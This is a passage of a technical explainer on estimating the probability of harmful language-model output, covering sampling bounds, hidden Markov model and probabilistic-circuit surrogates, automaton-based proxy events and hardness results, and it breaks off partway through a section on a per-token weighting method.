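# Bounding the probability of harmful text from a language model with exactly computable surrogate models

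## What is the probability of a harmful continuation, and why can a language model not compute it?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. To write an answer, a program runs the network on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Researchers call such models autoregressive. Because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different answers, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse a given request 9,999 times and comply on the next try.

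The network's weights, the prompt and the way the program draws tokens determine the exact probability of that rare compliance, but computing that probability is far harder than running the model. One approach is to fit a simpler model that imitates the language model, compute the probability exactly for the simpler model, and then work out how accurate the result is for the original.

### From next tokens to a harm probability

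Write p for the language model, x for the prompt and y₁…yₙ for a continuation, meaning the n tokens that follow the prompt. The chain rule of probability turns next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole continuation by multiplying them:

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

(Padding fills the remaining places when an answer ends early.) Scoring one given continuation this way is cheap.

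Now let a judge read each finished continuation and label it harmful or harmless. The harm event, A, is the set of continuations with the label "harmful", and the harm probability is the total of their probabilities:

p(A | x) = the sum of p(y₁…yₙ | x) over all y₁…yₙ in A

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call the same sum "harmful reachability" in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They point out that an observed refusal is evidence about only one of the model's possible answers. Suppose the first token opens a refusal with probability 0.95, and otherwise the answer turns harmful with probability 0.2. The probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, even though the most likely answer is a refusal and a single test would usually find no harm.

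The probability of a harmful continuation depends on the judge as well as the model. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and require only that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. This condition lets a search stop as soon as the judge marks a partial text as harmful, but a judge who considers the whole answer may not satisfy it. A judge that gives graded scores also needs a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that returns one of five scores from 0 to 1, and count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 can add answers to A but not remove any, so p(A | x) may rise even though the model hasn't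 changed.

### One prompt or a population of prompts

The harm probability p(A | x) is defined for a single prompt x. Much safety testing instead measures the rate of harmful answers over a collection of prompts, which is roughly the average of p(A | x) over the collection. This average can differ greatly from the harm probability of a particular prompt. If one prompt in ten thousand has a harm probability of 0.1 and the rest have a harm probability of zero, the average is one in a hundred thousand, but the person who sends the bad prompt faces a risk ten thousand times higher.

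*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rates with the model's randomness removed. It always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one answer and the only randomness is in which prompt comes up. Angell and colleagues instead held the prompts fixed and sampled the answers. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no tricks added to get past the model's training, and drew 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced harm at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Testing one answer per prompt had therefore classed many prompts as safe when they had a small but nonzero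 probability of harm.

Even a small probability of harm matters when a model answers many queries. If it answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

### Why the sum is out of reach

A continuation of 32 tokens is a couple of sentences at most, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵⁰, of them. A machine scoring a billion billion continuations every second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

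Dropping the improbable branches helps only partly, because together they can hold much of the total probability. At each step, Kapoor and colleagues keep only the most probable tokens that together cover a chosen share of the probability, up to a maximum number of tokens. If that maximum never excludes a token, a share of 99% per step guarantees coverage of 0.99³², or about 72%, of the total after 32 tokens. Any part of the remaining 28% could be harmful. This may not matter for comparing two models, their main use of the method, but it means the method cannot certify that harm is rarer than one in a million.

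The large number of continuations does not by itself make their probabilities hard to sum, though. A hidden Markov model, a much older kind of sequence model with a small set of internal states, also spreads its probability over 2 × 10¹⁵⁰ continuations, yet a short program can compute the exact total probability of many subsets of them. The current state holds everything the model retains about the past, so the program can merge all the histories that lead to the same state. Such merging rarely helps with a neural language model, because two different histories almost never lead to the same state. Its internal state is a function of the whole history, as *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) explains.

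There are also proofs that, given standard assumptions in complexity theory, no general shortcut exists, even for simple events. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the probability that a text ends in the word "love". To see why this can be hard to compute, imagine a model that writes n random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and then writes "love" if the bits satisfy some fixed logical formula and "hate" if they do not. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. But the probability of ending in "love" is the number of bit strings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2ⁿ, and counting those strings is the standard example of a #P-complete problem. (#P is a class of counting problems; a fast algorithm for its hardest members would imply P = NP.) More generally, *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows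 that unless every #P problem has a fast algorithm, some functions are easy to evaluate at any one point but infeasible to sum. Even the probability of one string can be hard to compute, because most strings can be split into tokens in several ways. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) shows that adding up a language model's probability over all the ways to split a string is #P-hard.

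Approximating the probability is also hard. In the "love" example, the probability is zero if no bit string satisfies the formula and at least 1/2ⁿ otherwise. Any method guaranteed to estimate it to within, say, a factor of two would distinguish these cases and so decide whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. Dan Roth proved similar results about approximate reasoning in 1996, and *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites him in calling it "often intractable" to condition a language model on a keyword at the end of a sentence. These hardness results concern relative error. The sampling described below can easily get within 0.01 of the true value, but an estimate with that much error is useless for an event with probability one in a million.

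These theorems cover worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every autoregressive model, but a particular trained network might still have a structure that an algorithm could exploit. The probabilities of some events are also easy to compute on any model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives the example of a condition that depends only on the first few tokens.

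The event can make the sum hard even when the model is easy to sum over. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, consider events defined by a nondeterministic automaton, a finite-state machine that reads tokens one by one and may have several possible moves at each. Counting the texts of length n that such a machine accepts is #P-complete, even though the count weights every text equally and involves no language model. Unlike in the "love" example, a fast randomized approximation exists here. The sum is even harder when the judge is a neural network, which has no small set of states to track. An exact answer therefore usually requires replacing both the model and the event with simpler ones.

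### Sampling instead of summing

The obvious alternative is to draw k continuations from the language model, have the judge label them, and divide the number of harmful ones by k. This estimate is unbiased and needs no assumption about how the network works, but it requires many samples when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is one in a million, reducing the typical error to 10% of the true value takes about a hundred million samples.

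Often none of the sampled continuations is harmful, so the estimate is zero even though the true probability may not be. If the true probability is π, all k samples are harmless with probability (1 − π)ᵏ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/k. So after k harmless samples, we can be 95% confident that the probability of harm is at most about 3/k. Ruling out a rate of one in a million for a single prompt takes about three million samples, or about 96 million generated tokens if each sample is 32 tokens long.

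The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. If x of k texts are harmful, the interval's upper end is the value of π at which x or fewer harmful texts would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. It covers the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Four harmful texts in 10,000 give an interval from about 0.0001 to 0.001, with the upper end roughly nine times the lower. With no harmful texts, the upper end is about 3.7/k instead of 3/k, because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between the two ends. Assigning the whole 5% to the upper end gives the 3/k bound again.

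Nazeri and colleagues show that a small sample leaves a wide interval. In one of their experiments, with 1,000 generated tokens per setting and answers of up to 128 tokens, they found no harmful text and obtained a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 0.264, which is what the formula gives for twelve answers. More computing power would narrow the interval, but the sampling has to be repeated for every new prompt, and after every token if someone wants to follow the risk while an answer is being written.

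### Replacing the model

The surrogate approach fits a simpler distribution q to the language model's continuations and uses q(A | x) in place of p(A | x). It chooses q from a family for which the sum over A can be computed exactly and quickly, such as hidden Markov models or the more general probabilistic circuits. The main advantage, described in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that one fitted q can be used to compute the probabilities of many different events without further training, because q imitates the language model in general. Since the sum is exact, any error comes from the difference between q and p, or from using q to compute a slightly different quantity. This error can enter in four places.

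The most obvious problem is how well the surrogate fits the language model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model to imitate GPT-2 large, an early language model from OpenAI, and gave it a sentence about someone being fired "after just one". Changing the person from a coach to an employee should make "season" or "game" much less likely as the next word, but it barely changed the surrogate's prediction. A surrogate this insensitive to context could assign similar risks to a harmless prompt and a dangerous one. The usual measure of fit is the KL divergence from the language model p to the surrogate q, which is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every text. Because it is an average, it gives little weight to texts that the language model writes once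 in a million times, which are the texts at issue here.

A second gap is the difference between the judge's verdict and the proxy event, a simpler event that replaces the verdict so that the surrogate can sum over it. If the proxy is a word list, it counts a warning that names a forbidden substance as harmful and misses harmful instructions that avoid the listed words. Even if the surrogate q matched the language model perfectly, it would give the exact probability of the proxy event rather than the probability that the judge finds the text harmful.

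The probability of a harmful continuation also depends on decoding settings, the rules by which a program draws tokens from the network's probabilities. The best known is temperature, a number that concentrates the distribution on the most likely tokens when low and flattens it when high. For one prompt and one small Llama model, Nazeri and colleagues found a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0. Their search had a limited budget, so the ratio between the true probabilities may be different. Still, changing the temperature changes the distribution, so a surrogate fitted to text drawn at one temperature does not describe the distribution at another.

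The remaining source of error is prompts unlike those used to fit the surrogate. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful continuation by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. A surrogate fitted to continuations of one wording may be useless for another, and users can word their requests however they like.

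A surrogate q is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that among the many prompts to which it assigns a 1% risk, about 1% of the language model's continuations are harmful. Because calibration describes averages, a calibrated surrogate can still be badly wrong on a single prompt. A sound bound gives a stronger guarantee, because it is proven to hold for the language model p itself, however poor the surrogate. For example, the total probability under p of the harmful continuations that someone has found is a sound lower bound, since any others can only increase the total. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound also applies directly to p, but with 95% confidence instead of certainty. On its own, q(A | x) is neither kind of bound on p(A | x), and turning it into one requires a separate argument about how much the two models can differ.

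## How do hidden Markov models and probabilistic circuits give an exact answer?

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, produces text by a much cruder mechanism than a neural network. At every position the model is in one of h states, and the state fixes the probabilities of the token at that position. The states are hidden in the sense that a reader sees only the tokens. Three tables of numbers define the whole model. The initial table q(z₁) gives the probability of starting in each state, the transition table q(z′ | z) gives the probability of moving from state z to state z′, and the emission table q(y | z) gives the probability of writing token y in state z. The probability of a text together with one particular sequence of states is a product of table entries:

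q(y₁…yₙ, z₁…zₙ) = q(z₁) q(y₁ | z₁) × q(z₂ | z₁) q(y₂ | z₂) × … × q(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) q(yₙ | zₙ)

The HMM uses the same tables at every position, and they can be large. *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) describes an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and two billion parameters, about half of them in the transition table. To cover answers of different lengths, Zhang, Dang and colleagues pad short texts to length n with an end-of-text token and build the HMM so that nothing else can follow that token.

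Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token only on the state at its own position. So if we knew the current state, the earlier text would tell us nothing more about what comes next. This is the Markov property, and it splits the risk value into two parts:

r_t = q(A | text so far) = the sum over states z of q(z | text so far) × q(A | z)

A forward pass through the text computes the first factor, a belief that gives the probability of each hidden state given the text. A backward pass from the end of the horizon computes the second factor, the chance of harm from each state.

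### The forward pass

Let F_t(z) be the probability that the HMM writes the first t tokens and is in state z at position t. At the first position it is q(z) q(y₁ | z). After that,

F_t(z) = q(y_t | z) × the sum over z′ of q(z | z′) F_{t−1}(z′)

The sum of F_t(z) over all states z is the probability of the text so far under q. Dividing each F_t(z) by this sum gives the belief.

We can work through a model with two states by hand, S for safe topics and R for risky ones (the states of a fitted HMM come without such labels). From S, the model stays in S with probability 0.9 and moves to R with probability 0.1. From R, it stays in R with probability 0.7 and moves to S with probability 0.3. Suppose the belief after some text is 0.8 for S and 0.2 for R, and the next token has probability 0.01 in S and 0.04 in R. Before we look at the token, the chance that the model is now in S is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2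 × 0.3 = 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for R. Multiplying by the token's probabilities gives 0.0078 and 0.0088, and dividing by their total gives a new belief of 0.47 for S and 0.53 for R, up from 0.2 for R before this step.

### The backward pass

Now let the harm event be the appearance of one forbidden token within the next three tokens. The token has probability 0.001 in S and 0.05 in R. The current state is the one that wrote the last token, so the model first moves and then writes. With one token left, the chance of meeting the forbidden token is

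from S: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

from R: 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0353

With more tokens left, either the next token is the forbidden one, or it isn't and the forbidden token turns up later. Write f(z) for the forbidden token's probability in state z, and B_k(z) for the chance of meeting it in the next k tokens. Then

B_k(z) = the sum over z′ of q(z′ | z) × [f(z′) + (1 − f(z′)) × B_{k−1}(z′)]

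For two tokens from S, this is 0.9 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0059) + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0353), or about 0.0146. Each further row of the table depends only on the row above it.

| Tokens left | Chance from S | Chance from R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00590 | 0.03530 |
| 2 | 0.01456 | 0.06054 |
| 3 | 0.02474 | 0.07992 |

So the chance that the forbidden token appears within three tokens is 0.0247 from S and 0.0799 from R. A belief of (0.8, 0.2) gives a risk value of 0.8 × 0.02474 + 0.2 × 0.07992 = 0.0358. If the suggestive token from the forward pass comes next, the belief becomes (0.47, 0.53), two tokens remain, and the risk value is 0.47 × 0.01456 + 0.53 × 0.06054 = 0.0389. The risk rises even though fewer tokens remain.

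With two states and three tokens, there are eight paths through the states from each starting point, few enough to list by hand. With 32,768 states and 32 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. The backward pass merges all the paths that pass through the same state at the same position, so it needs only about 32 × 32,768², or 34 billion, multiplications.

These answers are exact, up to rounding error, for the surrogate q but not for the language model. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) describes this problem as "garbage in, garbage out", because flawless inference on a model is worthless if the model is too far from reality.

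The recurrence above adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches directly, which avoids a rounding problem when harm is rare. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits, so subtracting the chance of avoiding the forbidden token from 1 would return zero for any risk much below 10⁻¹⁶.

### From one token to a pattern

Few harm events consist of a single token. One word can span two or three tokens, and a useful event might be the appearance of any phrase from a list. The backward pass then has to track how much of a phrase has already appeared.

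A deterministic finite automaton does this bookkeeping. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that assigns exactly one next state to each combination of state and token. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a text if it is in one of them after the last token. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a three-state automaton that accepts texts containing "gets cold". In state 0 no part of the phrase has just appeared, in state 1 the last token was "gets", and in state 2 the phrase is complete. From state 0, "gets" leads to state 1 and every other token leads back to 0. From state 1, "cold" leads to state 2, another "gets" leads back to 1, and any other token leads to 0. State 2 is accepting, and every token leads from it back to itself. If one edge stands for all the tokens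 that cause the same move, this automaton has six edges.

The backward pass now runs over pairs of a hidden state z and an automaton state s. Write E(z′, s→s′) for the total probability, in hidden state z′, of the tokens that move the automaton from s to s′. Then

B_k(z, s) = the sum over z′ of q(z′ | z) × the sum over s′ of E(z′, s→s′) × B_{k−1}(z′, s′)

With no tokens left, B₀(z, s) is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The text so far determines the automaton's current state s, so the risk value is again a weighted sum of B_k(z, s) over the hidden states z, with the belief in each z as its weight.

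Suppose the harm event in the two-state model is a two-token phrase. Its first token has probability 0.02 in S and 0.1 in R, and its second is the forbidden token from before. With one token left, the model can complete the phrase only from automaton state 1, and the probability is again 0.0059 when the hidden state is S and 0.0353 when it is R. With two tokens left and none of the phrase written, the model must write both tokens in order, which from S has probability 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.0059 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0353, or about 0.0005. With three tokens left, the probability is 0.0011 from S and 0.0044 from R, so a belief of (0.8, 0.2) gives a risk value of 0.0018. If the text already ends in the phrase's first token, these probabilities rise to 0.0070 and 0.0396, and the same belief gives 0.0135, more than seven times as much.

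Because the automaton is deterministic, every text follows exactly one path through it, so the sum over pairs counts each text once. In the nondeterministic automata that Sun and Meel study, one text can have several accepting paths, and the same recurrence would count it several times.

### What the computation costs

Zhang, Kung and colleagues prove that, for an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h hidden states, generating n tokens under the constraint takes O(n m h²) time on top of running the language model. Nearly all of that time is spent computing the backward table, and Van den Broeck states the theorem directly as the time needed to compute the event's probability. For each of the n positions and h current states, the program goes through every combination of h next states and m edges, which gives n m h² steps. It also adds up the token probabilities on each edge for each hidden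 state, but only once, since these totals are the same at every position.

For "gets cold", with 32,768 hidden states and 32 tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which is little work for a modern graphics processor. A program can do fewer by computing the inner sum over s′ first and reusing it for all h values of the current hidden state z, since the sum does not depend on z. The h² term is then multiplied by the number of automaton states, three in this case, instead of the number of edges.

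The amount of computation grows linearly with the text length n and the automaton size m, and quadratically with the number of hidden states h. Making the surrogate more detailed therefore increases the computation faster than making the text longer. A more complicated event takes more computation only if its automaton is larger.

The automaton is often small. A phrase of L tokens needs L + 1 states. For a list of phrases, the standard Aho-Corasick algorithm builds a single automaton with at most about one state per token in the list. Automata can also check that a text ends in a certain way, contains an exact number of sentences or matches a regular expression. They can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", but "and" can make the automaton large because the numbers of states multiply. If ten keywords must all appear, the automaton needs at least one state for each possible set of keywords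 seen so far, and there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such sets.

Van den Broeck notes that an automaton can represent any event if the length of the text is fixed, but the automaton may be far too large to build. For example, to check whether the second half of a 32-token text repeats the first half word for word, an automaton reading from left to right needs a separate state for each possible first half. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible first halves.

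### Why one table serves every prompt

The table of B values depends on the HMM, the automaton and the number of tokens left, but not on the prompt. The prompt affects only the belief and the automaton's current state, which are used after the table is complete. A program can therefore fill in the table once for a given harm event and reuse it for every prompt. For a new prompt, it runs the forward pass and takes a weighted sum of h stored numbers. After each further token, it runs one more forward step and takes another weighted sum.

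The stored table for "gets cold" has 32 × 32,768 × 3 entries, or about three million. It also covers every horizon shorter than 32 tokens, because it has a row for each number of tokens left. A different harm event needs a new table, but the HMM does not change.

The saving disappears if the HMM changes with the prompt. Yidou-Weng and colleagues consider a neural network that predicts new HMM tables from the text so far. Such a surrogate could follow the context more closely, but the program would have to rebuild the backward table after every token, so the total work would grow with the square of the text's length. They chose instead to keep a single HMM and use a neural network only to supply the belief. The belief is a list of h numbers, and the sum stays exact wherever those numbers come from, so only the part of the model that looks ahead has to be simple.

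### Circuits of sums and products

The two passes use only additions and multiplications, in a fixed order. Probabilistic circuits are a more general kind of model built from the same operations. Peharz defines a circuit as a network without loops that has three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, for example over the token at one position. A product node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it. A sum node adds the values of the nodes that feed into it, using non-negative weights that we can take to total 1. If we feed in a complete text and compute each node's value from the inputs upwards, the value of the top node is the text's probability.

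Here is a small circuit for texts of two tokens:

q(y₁, y₂) = 0.6 × f(y₁) f(y₂) + 0.4 × g(y₁) g(y₂)

The circuit has one sum node, two product nodes and four input nodes. Suppose the forbidden token has probability 0.001 under f and 0.05 under g. To find the chance that neither token is forbidden, we replace the output of each input node with the total probability of its allowed tokens (0.999 for f, 0.95 for g) and evaluate the circuit as usual. The result is 0.6 × 0.999² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.9598, so the chance of at least one forbidden token is 0.0402. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are 2.5 billion two-token texts, and this single evaluation sums over all those that avoid the forbidden token.

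The shortcut is valid only if the circuit meets two conditions. First, it must be decomposable, meaning that the nodes feeding into a product node never share a token position. The sum of the products is guaranteed to equal the product of the sums only under this condition. Suppose instead that two inputs to a product node both give probability 1/2 to each of two possible tokens at the same position. The sum of their product over the two tokens is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but summing each input separately and then multiplying gives 1.

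The circuit must also be smooth, meaning that all the nodes feeding into a sum node cover the same positions. If one branch of a sum left out position 2, the circuit would give that branch's value to each of the 50,000 possible tokens there, but the shortcut would count it only once. This is easy to fix by multiplying the branch by an extra node for the missing position. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) points out that making a circuit smooth increases its size only polynomially, whereas decomposability is difficult to enforce once the circuit is built.

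When a circuit meets both conditions, the total probability of any partial assignment of tokens can be computed in a single pass, in time proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes the two conditions together as sufficient and necessary for computing sums over arbitrary sets of variables in one pass.

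A conditional probability is the ratio of two such totals. In the small circuit, the second token is forbidden with probability 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206. If the first token was forbidden, this probability rises to 0.0486. The tokens are independent within each product node, but the sum node makes them dependent. A forbidden first token is strong evidence for the second branch, so the branch weights shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.03 and 0.97. The forward pass updates the probabilities of the hidden states in the same way.

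### Determinism and the most probable text

A third condition, determinism, makes it easy to find the single most probable text. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete text, at most one of the nodes feeding into each sum node has a value above zero. Each sum then equals its largest term, so a program can find the most probable text by replacing every sum with a maximum. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, and that smoothness and decomposability alone do not make it easy.

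The small circuit isn't deterministic, because both branches can produce the same text. HMMs usually aren't either, since many paths through the hidden states can lead to the same tokens. (The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path of hidden states for a given text, which is different from finding the most probable text.) The harm probability can still be computed exactly, because it is a sum and not a maximum.

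A lack of determinism makes it harder to measure how good a surrogate is. Vergari and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two circuits can be computed quickly and exactly if both are deterministic and split the text in matching ways, and that the problem is #P-hard in general without determinism. Their method therefore doesn't cover the divergence between two ordinary HMMs, which aren't deterministic. It also doesn't cover the divergence between a surrogate and a language model, because a language model isn't a small circuit of this kind.

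### The HMM as a circuit

An HMM can be drawn as a circuit by working backwards from the last position. Each hidden state at each position t has an input node for its emission probabilities and a product node that multiplies this input by a sum node representing the rest of the text. The sum node weights the product nodes of position t + 1 by the transition probabilities and adds them. A final sum node at the top applies the initial probabilities. For n positions and h hidden states, the circuit has roughly n h² connections.

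The HMM's circuit is decomposable because each product node combines position t with the positions after t, so its inputs share no positions. It is also smooth, because all the nodes feeding into a sum node cover the same positions, from t + 1 to the end. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) lists the HMM among the architectures that are smooth and decomposable by construction.

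Evaluating this circuit from the inputs upwards is the same computation as the backward pass. In the example with S and R, we set the input nodes to the probability of any token except the forbidden one, which is 0.999 in S and 0.95 in R. The sum node for three remaining tokens from S then equals 0.9753, which is 1 − 0.0247 and agrees with the table.

### When a circuit can be multiplied by a constraint

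We can write a harm event as a function that is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for all others. The harm probability under q is then the sum, over all texts, of this function times q. If the function is itself a circuit, and its product with the circuit for q is still smooth and decomposable, a single pass through the product gives the sum.

The answer depends on how the product nodes split the text. Suppose a product node in q splits the positions into X₁ and X₂, and the matching node in the constraint c makes the same split. Then the factors pair up:

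q₁(X₁) q₂(X₂) × c₁(X₁) c₂(X₂) = [q₁(X₁) c₁(X₁)] × [q₂(X₂) c₂(X₂)]

The two brackets share no positions, so the new product node is decomposable, and the same step applies inside each bracket. Sum nodes can also be multiplied, which gives a sum over all pairs of their terms. But if q separates position 1 from positions 2 and 3, while the constraint separates positions 1 and 2 from position 3, the factors do not pair up, and there is no general way to regroup them without a huge increase in circuit size.

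Vergari and colleagues call two circuits compatible if their splits match, possibly after a rearrangement that takes little computation. They prove that computing the product of two compatible circuits takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Without compatibility, the problem is #P-hard, even if each circuit is deterministic and follows one consistent scheme of splits.

An HMM and an automaton are compatible because both separate the next token from everything after it. The automaton becomes a circuit with about n m connections. The product has one node for each pair of an HMM node and an automaton node at the same position, and these are the pairs (z, s) of the earlier recurrence. Because of this restriction to the same position, the product has about n m h² connections, which gives the theorem's running time.

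HMMs also work with constraints other than automata. Yidou-Weng and colleagues mention unambiguous context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. Simpler surrogates work with even more kinds of constraints. A mixture of branches in which all tokens are independent, like the small circuit above, is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. But within a branch, no token can depend on the one before it.

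Keeping a circuit tractable can require making it much larger. Peharz notes that a large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but that some distributions with a compact description in another form need an exponentially large circuit. So even with unlimited text for fitting, a surrogate can fail to match a language model because the circuit needed would be too large to build.

### Why a neural judge stays out of reach

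These methods don't help if a neural classifier decides which texts count as harmful. Even if the surrogate is simple, the classifier is not a small circuit compatible with it.

The difficulty arises even with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature of the text and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, to get a score between 0 and 1. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that computing the average score is #P-hard even if all the features are independent. The same holds for neural networks with sigmoid units. An HMM with a single hidden state already generates independent tokens, so a more elaborate surrogate can't make the problem easier.

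The sigmoid makes the exact average hard to compute. The average of a plain total is easy, because it equals the total of the averages. The average of an exponentiated total is also easy on an HMM when the classifier gives each token its own weight, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b turns the score into a product with one factor per token. The sigmoid of a + b does not separate into a part for a and a part for b, so averaging it exactly requires the whole distribution of the total. With arbitrary weights, nearly every subset of features can have a different total, so fifty yes-or-no features can give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different totals.

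Rounding the weights to a coarse grid would limit how many values the running total can take. If it can take only a thousand, an automaton with a thousand states can track it, but the rounded classifier only approximates the original. A large neural judge has no such running total, because its output can depend on any combination of words anywhere in the text.

These hardness results again concern only the worst case, and some judges are simple enough to average exactly. Vergari and colleagues show how to compute the exact average output of decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, over suitable circuits.

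If the judge is a neural network, we can still sample texts from the surrogate, which takes little compute, and have the judge label them. But this gives only a sampling estimate, so we lose the surrogate's main advantage, an exact sum. Measuring rare harm again requires judging a very large number of texts, and the result still describes the surrogate's texts instead of the language model's.

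## How is harm put into a form the surrogate can sum over, and does steering by it work?

Summing exactly over a hidden Markov model requires replacing the neural judge of harm with a proxy event. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* distinguishes syntactic constraints, which formal rules can express, from semantic ones such as toxicity or politeness. Its example is "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky even though no single word in it is. Most harm is semantic in this sense, so a simple proxy will misclassify some texts.

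### Phrases and patterns

The simplest proxy for harm is a list of forbidden words and phrases, which a single automaton can track. Regular expressions add wildcards, alternatives and repetition, so one pattern can cover many spellings of a word, or two words that occur close together.

Some short patterns need very large automata. Suppose the harm event is one listed word followed by another exactly ten tokens later. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last ten tokens were the first word, so it needs at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. If any distance up to ten counts, only the most recent occurrence matters, and about a dozen states are enough.

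A nondeterministic automaton avoids this growth, since a regular expression with k symbols needs only k + 1 states. The ordinary backward pass would overcount the texts this automaton accepts, so Sun and Meel estimate the HMM's probability by sampling instead. Their program works backwards from the end of the text and stores a random sample of accepted completions for each pair of automaton state and hidden state. If a completion can be reached through several next states, the program keeps only the copy from the first of those states in a fixed order, so that each completion counts once. The number of stored completions divided by the sampling rate estimates the total probability of the accepted completions.

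The user chooses the relative error and the confidence level. The running time grows only polynomially, but it can still be long. For 32 tokens and an error of 10%, the algorithm's formula requires averaging about two million sets of samples for each pair of states. The guarantee also covers only the estimate's distance from the HMM's probability, not from the language model's.

### Grammars

Finite automata cannot track nesting of unlimited depth, which is common in program code and data formats. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) uses deterministic pushdown automata, which add a stack of symbols to the finite set of states. The automaton can read only the top symbol of the stack, and it accepts a text if the stack is empty at the end. Such automata can check the syntax of languages like SQL and JSON, so they could serve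 as proxies for harm that takes the form of code.

To empty the stack, the automaton must remove the top symbol and then everything beneath it. The program sums over how many tokens it takes to remove the top symbol, and over the hidden state and automaton state when the symbol is removed. Removing the top symbol and removing the rest are both smaller versions of the same problem, so filling in a table from short stretches of text to long ones gives the exact probability under the HMM in polynomial time.

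The table has to record the hidden state at both ends of each stretch. With 32,768 hidden states and 32 tokens, it needs at least 34 billion entries for every stack symbol, compared with three million for the phrase "gets cold". Scribner and colleagues tested their method on randomly initialised HMMs with just two hidden states and texts of up to ten tokens, and its answers matched a brute-force count.

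They also found that the finite-automaton method of Zhang, Kung and colleagues needs exponentially more memory as a string of balanced brackets gets longer. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of a stack. With one type of bracket, a finite automaton only has to track how many are open, so about n/2 states are enough for n tokens. The number of states does grow exponentially with depth when there are two types, because the automaton must also track the order of the open brackets.

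Tokenisation causes a further problem, because a language model's tokeniser often merges a word with the space before it, while a grammar may treat the two as separate symbols. Scribner and colleagues leave this mismatch to future work. Word lists have a similar weakness, because a list that contains only the usual way of splitting a word into tokens will miss the other splits. Even a grammar that matches the tokeniser perfectly describes only form, so it can establish that a database command is valid but not whether running it would do damage.

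### One weight per token

In *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck use a proxy that gives graded scores. Their method, TRACE, assigns every token y in the vocabulary a weight w(y) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text:

score(y₁…yₙ) = w(y₁) × w(y₂) × … × w(yₙ)

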